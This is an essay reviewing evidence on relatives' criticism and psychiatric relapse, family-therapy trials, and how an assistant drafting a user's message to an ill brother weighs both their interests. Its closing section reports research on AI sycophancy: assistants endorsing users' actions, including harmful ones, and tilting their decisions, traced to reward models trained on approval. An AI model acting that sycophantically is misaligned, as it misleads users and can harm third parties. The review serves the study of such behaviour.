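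Ma, Chan and colleagues, in *The predictive power of expressed emotion and its components in relapse*, describe the earlier correlation of 0.31 as showing that high expressed emotion goes with about a third of relapses. The correlation doesn't show that, but their own meta-analysis is the better guide. They searched for studies up to May 2020 and included only those that rated families first and then followed the patients. They excluded treatment trials because the treatment could have altered the outcome. This left 33 studies with 2,284 patients. The typical study had about 69 patients and lasted a little over a year.

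Thirty of the studies, with 1,853 patients, reported relapses in a form that the researchers could pool. The odds of relapse were 3.74 times as high for patients whose relatives rated high. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.75 to 5.09.

An odds ratio of 3.74 does not make relapse 3.74 times as likely, because odds compare the people who relapse with those who don't. Ma and colleagues report that 43.7 per cent of patients relapsed overall and that 50.9 per cent of families rated high. If *p<sub>H</sub>* is the risk of relapse in high families and *p<sub>L</sub>* the risk in low ones, then:

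0.509 × *p<sub>H</sub>* + 0.491 × *p<sub>L</sub>* = 0.437

[*p<sub>H</sub>* / (1 − *p<sub>H</sub>*)] ÷ [*p<sub>L</sub>* / (1 − *p<sub>L</sub>*)] = 3.74

Solving the two equations gives a relapse risk of roughly 28 per cent in families rated low and 59 per cent in those rated high. Using one end of the confidence interval gives 31 and 56 per cent, and using the other gives 24 and 62 per cent. These estimates are reconstructed from averages across very different studies, and Ma and colleagues don't report them.

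On these figures, relapse is about twice as common in families rated high. But around four in ten patients in those families stayed well during the study, and more than a quarter of patients with calm, uncritical relatives relapsed, so doctors couldn't use the rating to predict whether a particular patient would relapse.

The link was stronger in the shorter studies, with an odds ratio of 4.90 in the 20 studies that counted relapses within a year and 2.09 in the ten that ran longer. Ma and colleagues suggest that other influences on relapse change over time. Relatives change too, so a rating taken around one hospital stay may describe the household poorly two years later. Daniel left hospital six weeks ago, well within the period when the link is strongest.

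In *Integrity of literature on expressed emotion and relapse in schizophrenia*, Weintraub, Hall and colleagues (2017) tested whether the whole finding could come from researchers publishing only the results that worked. They used a p-curve analysis, which looks at how far significant results fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. If most of the findings were lucky or massaged, they should bunch just under the threshold. They concluded that the literature was sound. Ma and colleagues also estimated what the odds ratio would be if some small, unfavourable studies were missing, and it fell only to 3.28. The association is real, but we can conclude less from it about criticism than people often assume.

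### Criticism on its own

The odds ratio of 3.74 is for the overall rating, which combines criticism, hostility and overinvolvement. A family with a mother who hovers and weeps can therefore be in the same group as one with a father who says he wishes his son would leave. Maya's polished draft contains criticism but no overinvolvement, so the figure for critical comments alone is more relevant.

The figure for critical comments is smaller. Ten studies with 717 patients gave an odds ratio of 2.22 (confidence interval 1.16 to 4.26). When Ma and colleagues removed two studies with a high risk of bias, the ratio fell to 1.82 (0.94 to 3.52). That interval includes 1, so the remaining studies are compatible with no link, but most of it lies above 1 and a real link still seems more likely than not.

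If 46.9 per cent of relatives are rated as critical, the same arithmetic as before converts 2.22 into relapse risks of about 35 and 54 per cent, and 1.82 into about 37 and 51 per cent. These estimates are rougher still, because some studies that reported how many relatives were critical did not report relapse separately for patients with critical and non-critical relatives. A difference of 14 to 19 percentage points would still matter a great deal to patients if criticism caused it.

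Ma and colleagues found no clear link between relapse and either hostility or overinvolvement when they looked at each separately. Patients with warmer relatives relapsed less (odds ratio 0.35), but that result comes from two studies with 116 patients in total, which is too little evidence to base advice on.

Warmth may also change the effect of criticism. In the 1980s, a World Health Organization project compared families in Chandigarh, in northern India, with families in Denmark and Britain. Relatives in Chandigarh often combined high warmth with high criticism, which the researchers had rarely seen in Britain or America, and criticism there wasn't associated with more relapses. The researchers wondered whether the warmth had offset the criticism. Too few of the Indian relatives were highly critical for anyone to be sure, and Antić argues that the researchers romanticised what they took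 to be simple, traditional families. Still, most people would recognise the general idea that being called lazy feels different when it comes from someone who plainly loves you.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns parents and spouses. In ten studies where at least 80 per cent of the relatives were parents, the odds ratio for the overall rating was 2.73. Ma and colleagues give no separate figure for siblings.

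### Depression and bipolar disorder

Criticism from relatives may harm a recipient with depression as much as one with schizophrenia. The 1998 meta-analysis found that the link between criticism and relapse was stronger in mood disorders and eating disorders than in schizophrenia, although far fewer researchers had studied it in those disorders.

In bipolar disorder, which involves periods of depression and of mania, the evidence is patchier. Tong, Dye and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Expressed Emotion and Relapse of Bipolar Disorder*, found only seven usable studies, with 528 patients, and didn't pool their results. Four were cohort studies, which followed patients over time. In an American cohort of 64 patients, high expressed emotion predicted a return of depression (an odds ratio of 5.39) but not of mania. In another cohort, of 125 patients followed for two years, those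 with critical or overinvolved relatives relapsed no sooner than others, though their depression was more severe. A Japanese study of only 12 patients reported relapse in every patient whose relatives showed high expressed emotion and in none of the others.

Two Indian studies in the review compared families' attitudes with relapses or admissions that had already happened, so they can't show whether the attitudes came first. Years of hospital stays could make almost any relative critical.

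Some researchers measure criticism by asking the patient rather than the relative. In "Predictors of Relapse in Unipolar Depressives" (1989), Jill Hooley and John Teasdale followed 39 people who had been in hospital with depression. The best single predictor of relapse over the next nine months was each patient's answer to the question "How critical is your spouse of you?" It predicted relapse better than expressed emotion and marital unhappiness combined. In a British study that Tong and colleagues include, bipolar patients who felt more criticised were more likely to go into hospital over the following year, with an odds ratio of 3.33 after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

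Perceived criticism is closer than the Camberwell interview to what happens when someone opens a harsh text, because it measures criticism that has reached the patient. But a person who is becoming depressed again may hear criticism in remarks that others would find neutral, so the score may partly be an early symptom of the relapse it predicts.

### Experiments with recorded criticism

Experiments avoid the problem of who affects whom, because the experimenter decides what people hear. In a brain-imaging study published in 2005, Hooley and colleagues played people recordings of their own mothers criticising and praising them. In participants who had never been depressed, activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps to control emotion rose when they heard the criticism. Participants who had fully recovered from depression didn't show this response.

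These recording studies are the best evidence that critical words from a close relative can affect vulnerable people differently, since nothing the participants did that day could have provoked the recordings. But the studies are small and measure brain activity over only a few minutes. They don't show whether the people who responded that way were the ones who later became ill again. It would be unethical to test this by randomly assigning recently discharged patients to be criticised by their relatives.

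### Whether illness causes the criticism

The most obvious rival explanation is that people who are more ill, or harder to live with, attract more criticism and also relapse more. If a man shouts at night, refuses to wash and accuses his mother of poisoning him, she will probably criticise him, and he may return to hospital whatever she says.

There is good reason to think this happens. Ferentinos and colleagues found that parents were more critical when the patient behaved aggressively and when the parents found that behaviour a heavier burden. Parents were also more critical of patients who had attempted suicide. The researchers measured everything at about the same time, so the study can't rule out that criticism made the patients aggressive.

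The nurses' recordings are stronger evidence, because the nurses had no family history with the residents, were paid, and went home at the end of a shift. Still, 54 per cent of their recordings rated high on criticism, almost as many as the parents' 59 per cent. Some of the criticism must therefore come from the work of caring for very ill people, and not only from a particular family's character.

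Expressed emotion also changes over time. In Chandigarh, relatives made far fewer critical and hostile comments a year after the first interview, when many patients were better. Vaughn and Leff rated relatives around the time of a hospital admission, when the relative had usually just lived through the worst weeks of the illness. A high score could therefore partly reflect how bad those weeks were.

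Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing patients who are equally ill. Brown's group did so in 1962 and still found the link. But Ma and colleagues judged that 76 per cent of the reports they reviewed had not properly assessed other factors that might explain the result. They also pooled only unadjusted odds ratios, because the studies that did adjust had adjusted for different factors. The odds ratio of 3.74 is therefore a raw comparison of two groups of families, and an unknown part of it is due to how ill the patients were.

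Medication makes it harder to tell whether criticism causes relapse. Stopping medication is among the strongest predictors of relapse, so if patients in critical homes skip more doses, relapses caused by the missed doses may look like an effect of criticism. But criticism could be why they skip doses, for instance because a parent's nagging leads to an argument over every tablet. A researcher who adjusted for medication would then leave out part of the harm the criticism caused.

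Illness can also lead to criticism by tiring the carers. *Schizophrenia in a member of the family* (Lippi, 2016) lists what relatives report, including lost income, broken sleep, holidays they can't take, fear of violence, and friends who stop visiting. The burden is heavier when the patient has severe symptoms, is out of work or neglects himself, and tired people are more critical. In Maya's flat, the illness may have led to the unpaid rent, which may have exhausted her and led to the insult, all before the insult could affect the illness.

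Calling a patient lazy is also a common mistake. Schizophrenia often brings a loss of drive, feeling or interest in other people, which psychiatrists call negative symptoms. Lippi's example of criticism that families should learn to stop is accusing the patient of being lazy and sitting around doing nothing. He adds that relatives high in expressed emotion tend to believe that the patient could control the symptoms. Knowing the diagnosis doesn't always prevent this mistake. The anthropologist Janis Jenkins found that English-speaking American families talked fluently about chemical imbalances in the brain and still described their relatives as lazy.

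Illness very probably causes some of the criticism, but most likely each worsens the other. For example, a difficult month may make a sister short-tempered, and her temper may make the next month harder. Three findings suggest that relatives' criticism does affect patients. The ratings of criticism came before the relapses, the link remained when Brown's group allowed for how ill the men were, and recorded criticism affects people who did nothing to provoke it. None of these findings shows how much of the link this effect explains. Trials that teach families to talk differently offer a better test because they assign families to the teaching at random.

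### Families who feel blamed

Many relatives of people with schizophrenia dislike the idea that their criticism can make the illness return, having heard something similar before. In the 1940s and 1950s, some psychiatrists taught that cold or smothering "schizophrenogenic" mothers caused schizophrenia, and the psychiatrist John Rosen wrote in 1947 of a "perversion of the maternal instinct". That theory was discredited long ago. Brown distanced his work from it, saying that he studied ordinary family behaviour and the course of the illness, not its origin. But Antić shows that by the 1980s Leff and Vaughn were suggesting that overprotective parenting might also contribute to the first breakdown.

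Agnes Hatfield and colleagues at the National Alliance for the Mentally Ill, which American families founded, argued that the theory was still too close to older theories that blamed parents. They objected that sorting families into high and low treated a mother who was coping badly in the week of the interview as a bad type of mother. They also thought researchers looked for what families did wrong and overlooked the care they gave.

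Antić's examples make this complaint hard to dismiss. Raters treated two parents' decision to spend a week in hospital with their son as self-sacrificing, yet they spoke well of a mother who said she should have talked more with her son but "had forty other things going on". A parent could reasonably be unsure what the researchers expected of her.

In Britain, relatives founded the National Schizophrenia Fellowship in the early 1970s, soon after the journalist John Pringle published a letter about his son's illness. When Pringle had asked doctors whether to persuade his son to get up, wash and look for work, or to leave him alone, they told him to be patient. Hospitals were sending long-term patients home, and the Fellowship thought it wrong to hold families responsible for the outcome when they received so little help. Some relatives said it was like living on the edge of a volcano. The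 Fellowship first denied that anyone had proved a link between stressful families and symptoms. It later accepted that strong criticism was associated with a higher risk of relapse, and added that "such criticism is entirely understandable".

A relative's remark can be understandable and still do damage, so accepting the evidence doesn't seem to require blaming the families. The objection is much stronger against people who treat a high rating as a judgment of a relative's character, or who forget that the patient's illness helped to produce that rating.

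Users who ask an assistant to write to an ill relative are often that relative's carer. Daniel may be more fragile than Maya, but she has been paying for the flat and running it for six weeks. Lippi notes that carers rarely tell professionals how burdened they are, and they may first mention it to an assistant, which is available at any hour. Nothing in this research suggests that Maya's complaints to an assistant about Daniel will hurt him, as long as they stay in that conversation.

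Her complaint may also be an indirect request for help. She could be facing Pringle's question, about how much to expect of someone who has just come out of hospital, with no answer from anyone. An assistant could tell her about negative symptoms and suggest that she ask Daniel's hospital team for advice for herself. If it told her that her words could put her brother back in hospital, it would be claiming more than the studies show, and she may already be worrying about whether his illness is her fault.

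## Whether changing how families talk prevents relapse

Researchers can test whether relatives' criticism causes relapse by changing how relatives behave. In a trial, they randomly assign some families to a programme that teaches them about the illness and how to talk to each other, and the others to ordinary care. Random assignment should spread very ill patients and exhausted parents about evenly between the two groups. Studies that only follow families over time can't ensure this. If fewer patients relapse in the programme group, the programme is probably the reason.

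But a trial tests a whole programme, and an AI assistant could supply only a small part of one. The wording of Maya's text may matter to Daniel's health if families do better because they have learned to complain without insulting anyone, but it matters much less if they do better because someone notices when the patient stops taking his tablets.

### What families learn

Hahlweg and Baucom (2022), in *Family therapy for persons with schizophrenia*, describe the programmes that from about 1980 replaced therapies based on the idea that families cause schizophrenia. The designers of the new programmes assumed that some people have a lasting vulnerability to psychosis, and that stress, including at home, can bring on an episode. Patients took antipsychotic medication and attended about 20 sessions with their relatives in the first year. Therapists sympathised with everyone and didn't treat the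 family as sick.

Education usually comes first. A clinician explains the symptoms, the treatments and the early warning signs of relapse, as *Rehabilitation in Adults with Complex Psychosis* sets out. A sister might learn that her brother's lack of energy can be part of his illness.

The family then practises talking. In programmes based on the work of the psychiatrist Ian Falloon, a relative with a complaint learns to name one specific thing the other person did, say how it made them feel, and ask for something concrete. The other person listens without interrupting, asks about anything unclear, and repeats back what they understood. "You never do anything" might become "You didn't wash up last night, and I felt annoyed when I came in this morning. Please do it before you go to bed tonight." The therapist demonstrates, and the family rehearses in the session and practises at home. They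 also practise thanking each other and asking for things pleasantly.

A request to wash up is more useful than calling Daniel lazy because it gives him something specific to do. The drill also removes most of what raters count as hostility, but it doesn't remove criticism. A mother who made six specific complaints about the washing-up could still be rated highly critical.

The next step is problem solving, in which the family picks one problem, lists possible solutions before judging any of them, chooses one, agrees who will do what, and later checks whether it worked. Some programmes add other components. *Culturally adapting family interventions for people with schizophrenia in Indonesia* (Renwick, Susanti and colleagues, 2025) describes one with separate modules for education, feedback, stress management, problem solving and coping, and communication.

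### The first trials

In 1982 Julian Leff and colleagues in London published a trial of 24 patients who had schizophrenia and lived in close contact with relatives high in expressed emotion. Half the families got education, a relatives' group and family sessions. According to *This Week's Citation Classic*, 8 per cent of the 12 patients in these families relapsed over nine months (one person), compared with 50 per cent of the 12 in routine treatment (six people).

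Falloon and colleagues, whose first results also appeared in 1982, compared family sessions with individual treatment. Gerard Hogarty and colleagues in Pittsburgh compared family sessions, social skills training for the patient, both together, and neither. Nicholas Tarrier and colleagues compared a long family programme with a short one and with usual care. Most of the figures below come from *The Effect of Family Interventions on Relapse and Rehospitalization in Schizophrenia*, a meta-analysis of 25 trials.

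| Trial | Treatment added to medication | Patients | Relapsed, first year | Relapsed, by second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leff | Family programme | 12 | 8% | 40% |
| | Usual care | 12 | 50% | 78% |
| Falloon | Family sessions | 18 | 6% | 17% |
| | Individual treatment | 18 | 44% | 83% |
| Hogarty | Family sessions | 21 | 19% | 29% |
| | Social skills training | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| | Both | 20 | 0% | 25% |
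| | Usual care | 29 | 38% | 62% |
| Tarrier | Long family programme | 25 | 12% | 33% |
| | Short family programme | 14 | 43% | 57% |
| | Usual care | 15 | 53% | 60% |

These effects are very large for a talking treatment, but the groups were small. If two more of Leff's 12 patients had relapsed, the family programme's relapse rate would have been 25 per cent. The benefit in Tarrier's trial also shrank over time. Hahlweg and Baucom report that after eight years, 67 per cent of patients in the family intervention group had relapsed, against 88 per cent of comparable patients without it.

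Leff's group achieved the aims of its programme in 73 per cent of the families it worked with, and no patient in those families relapsed. Hogarty's group reported in 1986 that no patient relapsed in any household that went from high to low expressed emotion. Both results fit the idea that criticism causes relapse, and Leff's group presented its result as evidence for it. But although the teams chose at random which families got the programme, the families that changed were not a random selection. A mother whose son is recovering well has less to criticise, so the recovery may have calmed the household.

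Better family communication doesn't replace medication. In a Munich study, every family had communication and problem-solving training. Some patients stayed on a low dose of antipsychotics, while others gradually stopped and restarted only when warning signs appeared. After 18 months, 4 per cent of the low-dose group had relapsed, compared with 35 per cent of those who had stopped. If Daniel has stopped taking his tablets, that is probably more dangerous for him than anything his sister writes.

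The psychologist David Miklowitz adapted the approach into family-focused therapy for bipolar disorder, which takes 21 sessions over nine months and covers education, communication and problem solving. In a 2003 trial by Miklowitz and colleagues, 101 people with a recent episode took medication, and 31 of them also had the therapy with their families. The other 70 had two educational sessions and help in a crisis. Over two years, 35 per cent of the patients in family-focused therapy relapsed, compared with 54 per cent of the others. The approach seems to help outside schizophrenia too, though by a smaller margin than the early schizophrenia trials reported.

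### What the trials show together

Later and larger collections of trials still show a benefit from family programmes, but a smaller one. *The Effect of Family Interventions on Relapse and Rehospitalization in Schizophrenia* found an average effect equivalent to cutting relapse from about 60 to 40 per cent. The effect was about the same whether researchers counted worsening symptoms or readmission to hospital. This matters because trained relatives might manage a crisis at home instead of ringing the hospital, which would reduce readmissions without making patients any less ill.

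Bighelli, Rodolico and colleagues (2021), in *Psychosocial and psychological interventions for relapse prevention in schizophrenia*, combined 72 trials with 10,364 participants in a network meta-analysis. This method can compare two treatments that researchers have never tested against each other, if they have tested both against a third. At one year, the odds ratio for relapse with family interventions compared with usual care was 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.52). The team estimated that 16 per cent of patients relapse with a family intervention and 35 per cent with usual care.

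Bighelli and colleagues judged only one of the 85 trials they reviewed to be at low risk of bias, and 33 to be at high risk. Families always know whether they are getting the sessions, so their expectations may affect what they report.

The most cautious recent estimate comes from *Are interventions aimed at people with schizophrenia and their families more effective*, published in October 2024 by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Cochrane found 26 trials that compared family programmes with standard care and reported results for both patients and relatives. Its estimate for relapse soon after treatment uses only four of them, with 229 patients, and puts the risk about a third lower with a family programme (risk ratio 0.66, confidence interval 0.49 to 0.89). Two trials with 153 patients showed no clear difference in hospital admissions. Cochrane has low confidence in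 both results.

It is reasonable to conclude that family programmes prevent some relapses, though probably not as many as the first trials suggested.

### Whether the talking is what helps

In 2022 a team led by Alessandro Rodolico compared 11 kinds of family programme for schizophrenia across 90 trials with more than 10,000 patients. Basic education about the illness, with the patient present, reduced relapse the most. About 10 per cent of those patients relapsed within a year, compared with 37 per cent in regular care, according to Psychiatric News' *Family Interventions Benefit People With Schizophrenia*. These figures give an odds ratio of about 0.19. Programmes that added behavioural or skills training also reduced relapse, but by less.

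This weakens the case that better wording prevents relapse. If families who only attend classes do at least as well as families who also rehearse their complaints, rehearsing can't be essential.

Education could still work by changing how people talk. Maya might stop calling Daniel lazy once she understood why he finds it hard to get up. But relatives who know more about the illness may also notice warning signs sooner, or help the patient keep taking medication. Kim Mueser, a psychologist at Boston University who has long studied family education programmes, told Psychiatric News that the programmes worked partly because clinicians and families were in close contact, which makes treatment easier to monitor.

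The ranking is uncertain. In the analysis by Bighelli and colleagues, on which Rodolico also worked, fuller family programmes (odds ratio for relapse 0.35) looked better than education (0.56). Direct and indirect evidence combined gave an odds ratio of 0.62 for the fuller programmes against education (confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04), so education could be just as good.

The disagreement may arise partly because the categories overlap. Bighelli and colleagues counted a programme as education if it mainly gave information, even if it also taught some coping skills. *Next of kin involvement in mental health care services* lists further problems with Rodolico's analysis, including indirect comparisons, many trials at high risk of bias, and varying definitions of relapse. The safer conclusion is that nobody has shown that the communication training adds anything, though it may.

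Treating only the patient can also prevent relapse. Bighelli and colleagues found odds ratios for relapse of 0.45 for cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps patients to question delusions and cope with symptoms, and 0.63 for educating patients about their illness. In a 1997 trial, Hogarty's group compared family sessions with "personal therapy", which was for the patient alone and did not teach relatives how to phrase complaints. Among patients who lived with their families, 9 per cent of those in personal therapy relapsed in the first year, compared with 33 per cent of those in family sessions. After three years the figures were 14 and 53 per cent.

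Mutual support alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent relapse. Bighelli and colleagues found no clear reduction in relapse when relatives only met to support each other (odds ratio 0.80, confidence interval 0.36 to 1.74), though few trials had tested this. Relatives probably need to learn about the illness or about how to talk.

The best way to isolate the drill's effect would be to give every family the same education and the same contact with clinicians, and teach the drill to a random half. Without trials like that, researchers have to guess at the mechanism. Renwick and colleagues say the critical elements of family intervention remain unclear. Findings also conflict on who should attend. Patients took part in the most successful programmes in Rodolico's analysis, but Barlati, Nibbio and Vita (2024), in *Evidence-based psychosocial interventions in schizophrenia*, describe another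 meta-analysis in which programmes for carers alone did better. They advise caution about that result because there were signs that unfavourable studies had gone unpublished.

### Early psychosis and calm families

Daniel has had one episode, and the evidence is weaker for people at that stage. Claxton, Onwumere and Fornells-Ambrojo (2017), in *Do Family Interventions Improve Outcomes in Early Psychosis?*, reviewed 14 studies of people who had recently become psychotic or were at risk of it. In the seven that reported relapse at the end of treatment, the risk with a family programme was 0.58 times the risk without one (confidence interval 0.34 to 1.00). In the three that followed patients for longer, the ratio was 0.98, which is almost no difference, but the interval (0.32 to 2.99) is wide enough to include a large fall or a large rise in risk.

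One of those three was a Hong Kong trial with good results. The ratio for the other two was 1.50, which means that more patients relapsed with the programme, although Claxton and colleagues describe this result as favouring family intervention. It is weak evidence that the programme did harm, because one of the two studies was not randomised. That study compared patients whose families took part with patients whose families had refused or had not been offered the programme.

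The same review found that family programmes substantially reduced relatives' criticism, but that finding depends on a single Australian trial. When Claxton and colleagues left that trial out, the other two showed no reduction.

Williams, Ostinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing interventions for early psychosis*, used 37 trials with 4,599 participants to try to separate the effects of each part of early treatment. They found benefits from giving each patient a case manager and from psychological treatment, but reported none from the family component. However, they measured symptoms, not relapse, and fewer than a third of the treatment groups had included families, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

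Training may also not help families who already get on. Don Linszen and colleagues in the Netherlands gave 76 young patients good individual care after a recent first illness, and added 18 family sessions for about half of them. Relapse rates were 16 per cent with the family sessions and 15 per cent without. Among patients whose relatives had been low in expressed emotion, those in family sessions relapsed slightly more often. Linszen's group suggested that the sessions might have put these families under extra stress. The difference was small and could be chance, but it is a reason not to give every family the same advice. If Maya and Daniel have always been blunt but fond of each other, a carefully therapeutic text might worry him more than her usual manner.

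### From a year of sessions to one message

To apply these trials to Maya's text, you have to assume several things that the researchers didn't test.

One is that the criticism researchers measure in interviews and questionnaires resembles the words that relatives send to the patient. Some evidence suggests that training changes actual conversation. In three of the trials that Claxton and colleagues reviewed, with 150 participants, families communicated with less conflict after family programmes. In one of these, for adolescents at risk of psychosis, clinicians rated how the families communicated. So relatives probably learn to talk differently to each other, and not just to researchers. But none of the three trials measured text messages, which have no tone of voice, so Daniel would have to guess whether "I want you out" was furious or tired.

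The difference in scale is a bigger problem, because the trials changed months of daily contact. Longer programmes also worked better. In *The Effect of Family Interventions on Relapse and Rehospitalization in Schizophrenia*, programmes of two to ten weeks had about half the effect of those lasting nine months or more. Bighelli and colleagues found no clear benefit from family programmes at six months. In Rodolico's analysis, one or two educational sessions did not clearly reduce relapse, so one gentler text is unlikely to have much effect.

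In Bighelli and colleagues' estimates, relapse at one year was 19 percentage points lower with a family intervention. Suppose, generously, that all of this reduction came from how relatives talk and was spread evenly over one conversation a day for a year. Each conversation would then account for about 0.05 of a percentage point, or one relapse prevented per roughly 1,900 conversations.

The effect may not be spread evenly across conversations. A message telling someone to leave his home could do more damage than a month of grumbling about the dishes, though much of that damage would come from losing the home rather than from the wording. A risk too small for Maya to notice could still affect some people when a company's assistant writes a very large number of family messages. And a user who has the assistant write every message to an ill relative, week after week, comes much closer to the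 conditions of the trials than Maya does with a single text.

Most recipients also differ from the patients in these studies. A father without a psychotic illness is not at risk of relapse, so the trials give his son no reason to word a message carefully, though ordinary kindness might. In the 2001 meta-analysis of 25 trials, the effect was about twice as large in trials restricted to schizophrenia as in those that mixed diagnoses, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. At least a third of people with schizophrenia have no relatives who are both in regular contact and willing to take part. The relatives who do take part are mostly parents, and they have agreed to spend months trying to get on better, whereas Maya is a sister who wants her brother to move out.

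The least tested assumption is that a considerate message drafted by an assistant helps as much as a relative who has learned to be considerate. A mother who has learned to speak calmly can do so again in the next conversation. If an assistant writes a calm message for Maya to send Daniel, but she still believes he is lazy, he may read the message and then hear what she really thinks an hour later. He might find this more confusing than plain anger.

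The closest thing to a test is two trials in which carers worked through a written self-help guide to solving problems at home. In the Hong Kong trial, carers spent five months on the guide, with some meetings and a weekly phone call, and fewer patients went back into hospital. Criticism fell in the Australian trial, which used five weekly modules. These carers learned from written material, as a user might learn from an assistant, but they studied it for weeks and then chose their own words. The trials therefore give more support to an assistant that explains to Maya why Daniel may be struggling to get up than to one that only edits her sentences.

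An assistant could also tell her that family programmes exist. English guidelines recommend them for people with schizophrenia, but few families are offered one. Mueser says this is because "it's nobody's job to make sure they're provided."

The trials also didn't test the effect of making families harsher. Researchers tried to make some families less critical and compared them with families left as they were. If less criticism protects patients, more criticism plausibly endangers them, but the polished draft adds one line of contempt to a message that was already going to be angry, and no trial can show what effect that line would have.

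Because of these gaps, the assistant can't promise Maya that a better-worded message will keep Daniel out of hospital. But the gaps don't show that a harsh text is safe for him. Leaving out two words that Maya may not need has a small and uncertain chance of protecting his health. That chance matters if his interests should decide between drafts that serve her about equally well, but it doesn't justify overriding her if she has a good reason for wanting the harsher one.

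### Maya's message by the drill

The drill needs a specific behaviour, a feeling and a request. Maya has supplied the behaviour and the request, and her anger is obvious from what she typed:

> Daniel, you still owe your share of the rent and you haven't done any of the housework. I'm angry about both. Please move out by Friday, and tell me tomorrow how you plan to pay what you owe.

This is close to the firm draft, but it also states that Daniel's sister is angry, which he would have had to work out from the firm draft. In the drill, family members state their anger once, in plain words, and attach it to something that happened, though people sometimes imagine that therapists want families to hide their anger.

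The assistant should ask her whether the message matches what she feels before she sends it. "I'm worried about you" would sound warmer, but it would be false if she isn't worried.

A therapist would probably also ask about the request. In family sessions people usually ask for something the other person can do and then go on living with them, such as paying £50 this week or cleaning the kitchen on Sunday. "Move out by Friday" is specific enough, but it skips the stage at which the family looks for other solutions. Maya may have been through all that already. If she hasn't, and what she mainly wants is the money and some help, the assistant could offer her a smaller request:

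> Daniel, you still owe your share of the rent and you haven't done any of the housework. I'm angry about both. Please tell me tonight how much you can pay this week, and clean the kitchen before I get home tomorrow.

She should get this version only as an alternative, with a clear note that it leaves out the deadline.

Neither message includes the last step, listening, because Maya can only do that after Daniel replies. The assistant could add "I'll listen to what you have to say", but she would still have to do it. In a family session, a therapist would be there to stop her from interrupting him.

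## Whether the assistant changes what the user decides to send

Maya can talk to an assistant about Daniel for as long as she likes before she asks for a message, whereas in a family session she would have to make her complaint in front of him. Suppose she starts out wanting to ask him for the rent, then lists her grievances and asks whether she is being unreasonable. The assistant replies that she has been more than patient and deserves a home she can relax in. Ten minutes later, she asks it for a text telling Daniel to leave by Friday.

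People who think the assistant should serve only Maya assume that she makes the decision and the assistant finds the words. But if the assistant's agreement helped produce her decision, a faithful draft carries out a wish she might not have had that morning, and her autonomy is a weaker defense of the draft. Other people would use Daniel's interests only to choose between drafts that serve Maya about equally well. The assumption matters to them too, because the assistant judges the drafts by Maya's aims, which it may have shifted.

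### How training on approval produces agreement

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with its user, or validate them, more than the facts warrant, with or without flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you". The answer contradicts the user but tells them what they probably hoped to hear.

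Much of the assistant's tendency to take the user's side comes from the scoring model that learns people's preferences during training. People judging replies to a complaint about a brother may slightly prefer the one that takes the complainer's side, say 55 in 100. The scoring model then learns to score such replies a little higher. Because training pushes the assistant towards whatever scores best, the assistant may end up taking the user's side in far more than 55 per cent of quarrels. The judges also decide within minutes, before anyone has sent a text or received an answer to it.

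Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) report in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by an Anthropic researcher, that companies now also train assistants on written principles, but that human feedback is still central. They looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgments that aren't really theirs, or to actions that conflict with their values. In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to do this got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

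Sharma's team also tested a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 360 conversations that invited a bad answer, for instance by asking the assistant to settle a moral question for the user. They then sampled 32 answers to each and used the scoring model to choose among them. Bad answers were about as common among its choices as in the full sample. Training an assistant with that scoring model would therefore have left its tendency to take over users' judgments about the same.

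### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on three collections of text. The first contained 3,027 general requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where the vote went against the writer. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying about when you sent a document. An AI model then judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done.

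On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of those posts. On the advice requests, people affirmed the user 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher, at about 87 per cent. The models affirmed the harmful acts 47 per cent of the time.

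The human rate on Reddit was zero because the researchers had picked posts that readers condemned. The 87 per cent figure also excludes replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University doubted that the human responses used in the comparison, popular online comments and expert replies, show how people respond to each other in ordinary life, where humans "are also likely to behave sycophantically". Simanaitis (2026) quotes the letter at length in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Meng's point seems right. Maya's best friend might well tell her that Daniel is taking advantage of her. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic assistant could seem less empathetic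 and be less pleasant to use.

In a response, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng's group agreed that the right comparison depends on the role people expect the assistant to play, such as adviser, neutral outsider, editor or helper. People often expect one system to fill several of these roles. The researchers had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute, because many users regard AI as objective. Judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. It is still unknown whether close friends would side with the user as often as the models do.

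Maya used her assistant as an adviser for ten minutes before she used it as an editor. People who want an assistant to serve only the user generally have an editor or a scribe in mind, rather than an adviser, and nobody expects an editor to say whether the writer of a letter is in the right.

Anthropic's figures for its own assistant are lower. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) started with a million conversations from March and April, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found roughly 38,000 in which someone asked what they should do in their personal life. About 4,500 of these (12 per cent) were about relationships. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of all the guidance conversations and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. A common form was agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only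 on the user's account.

Users also pushed back more in conversations about relationships, in 21 per cent of them compared with 15 per cent elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of those without. Anthropic gives the extra pushback as one of two reasons for the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations, but it can't explain much of it. If pushback has the same effect there as elsewhere, six extra conversations in every hundred, each with a nine-point higher chance of sycophancy, add about half a percentage point to a gap of 16. Most of the gap must have another cause, perhaps the one-sided detail that people supply when they describe a quarrel.

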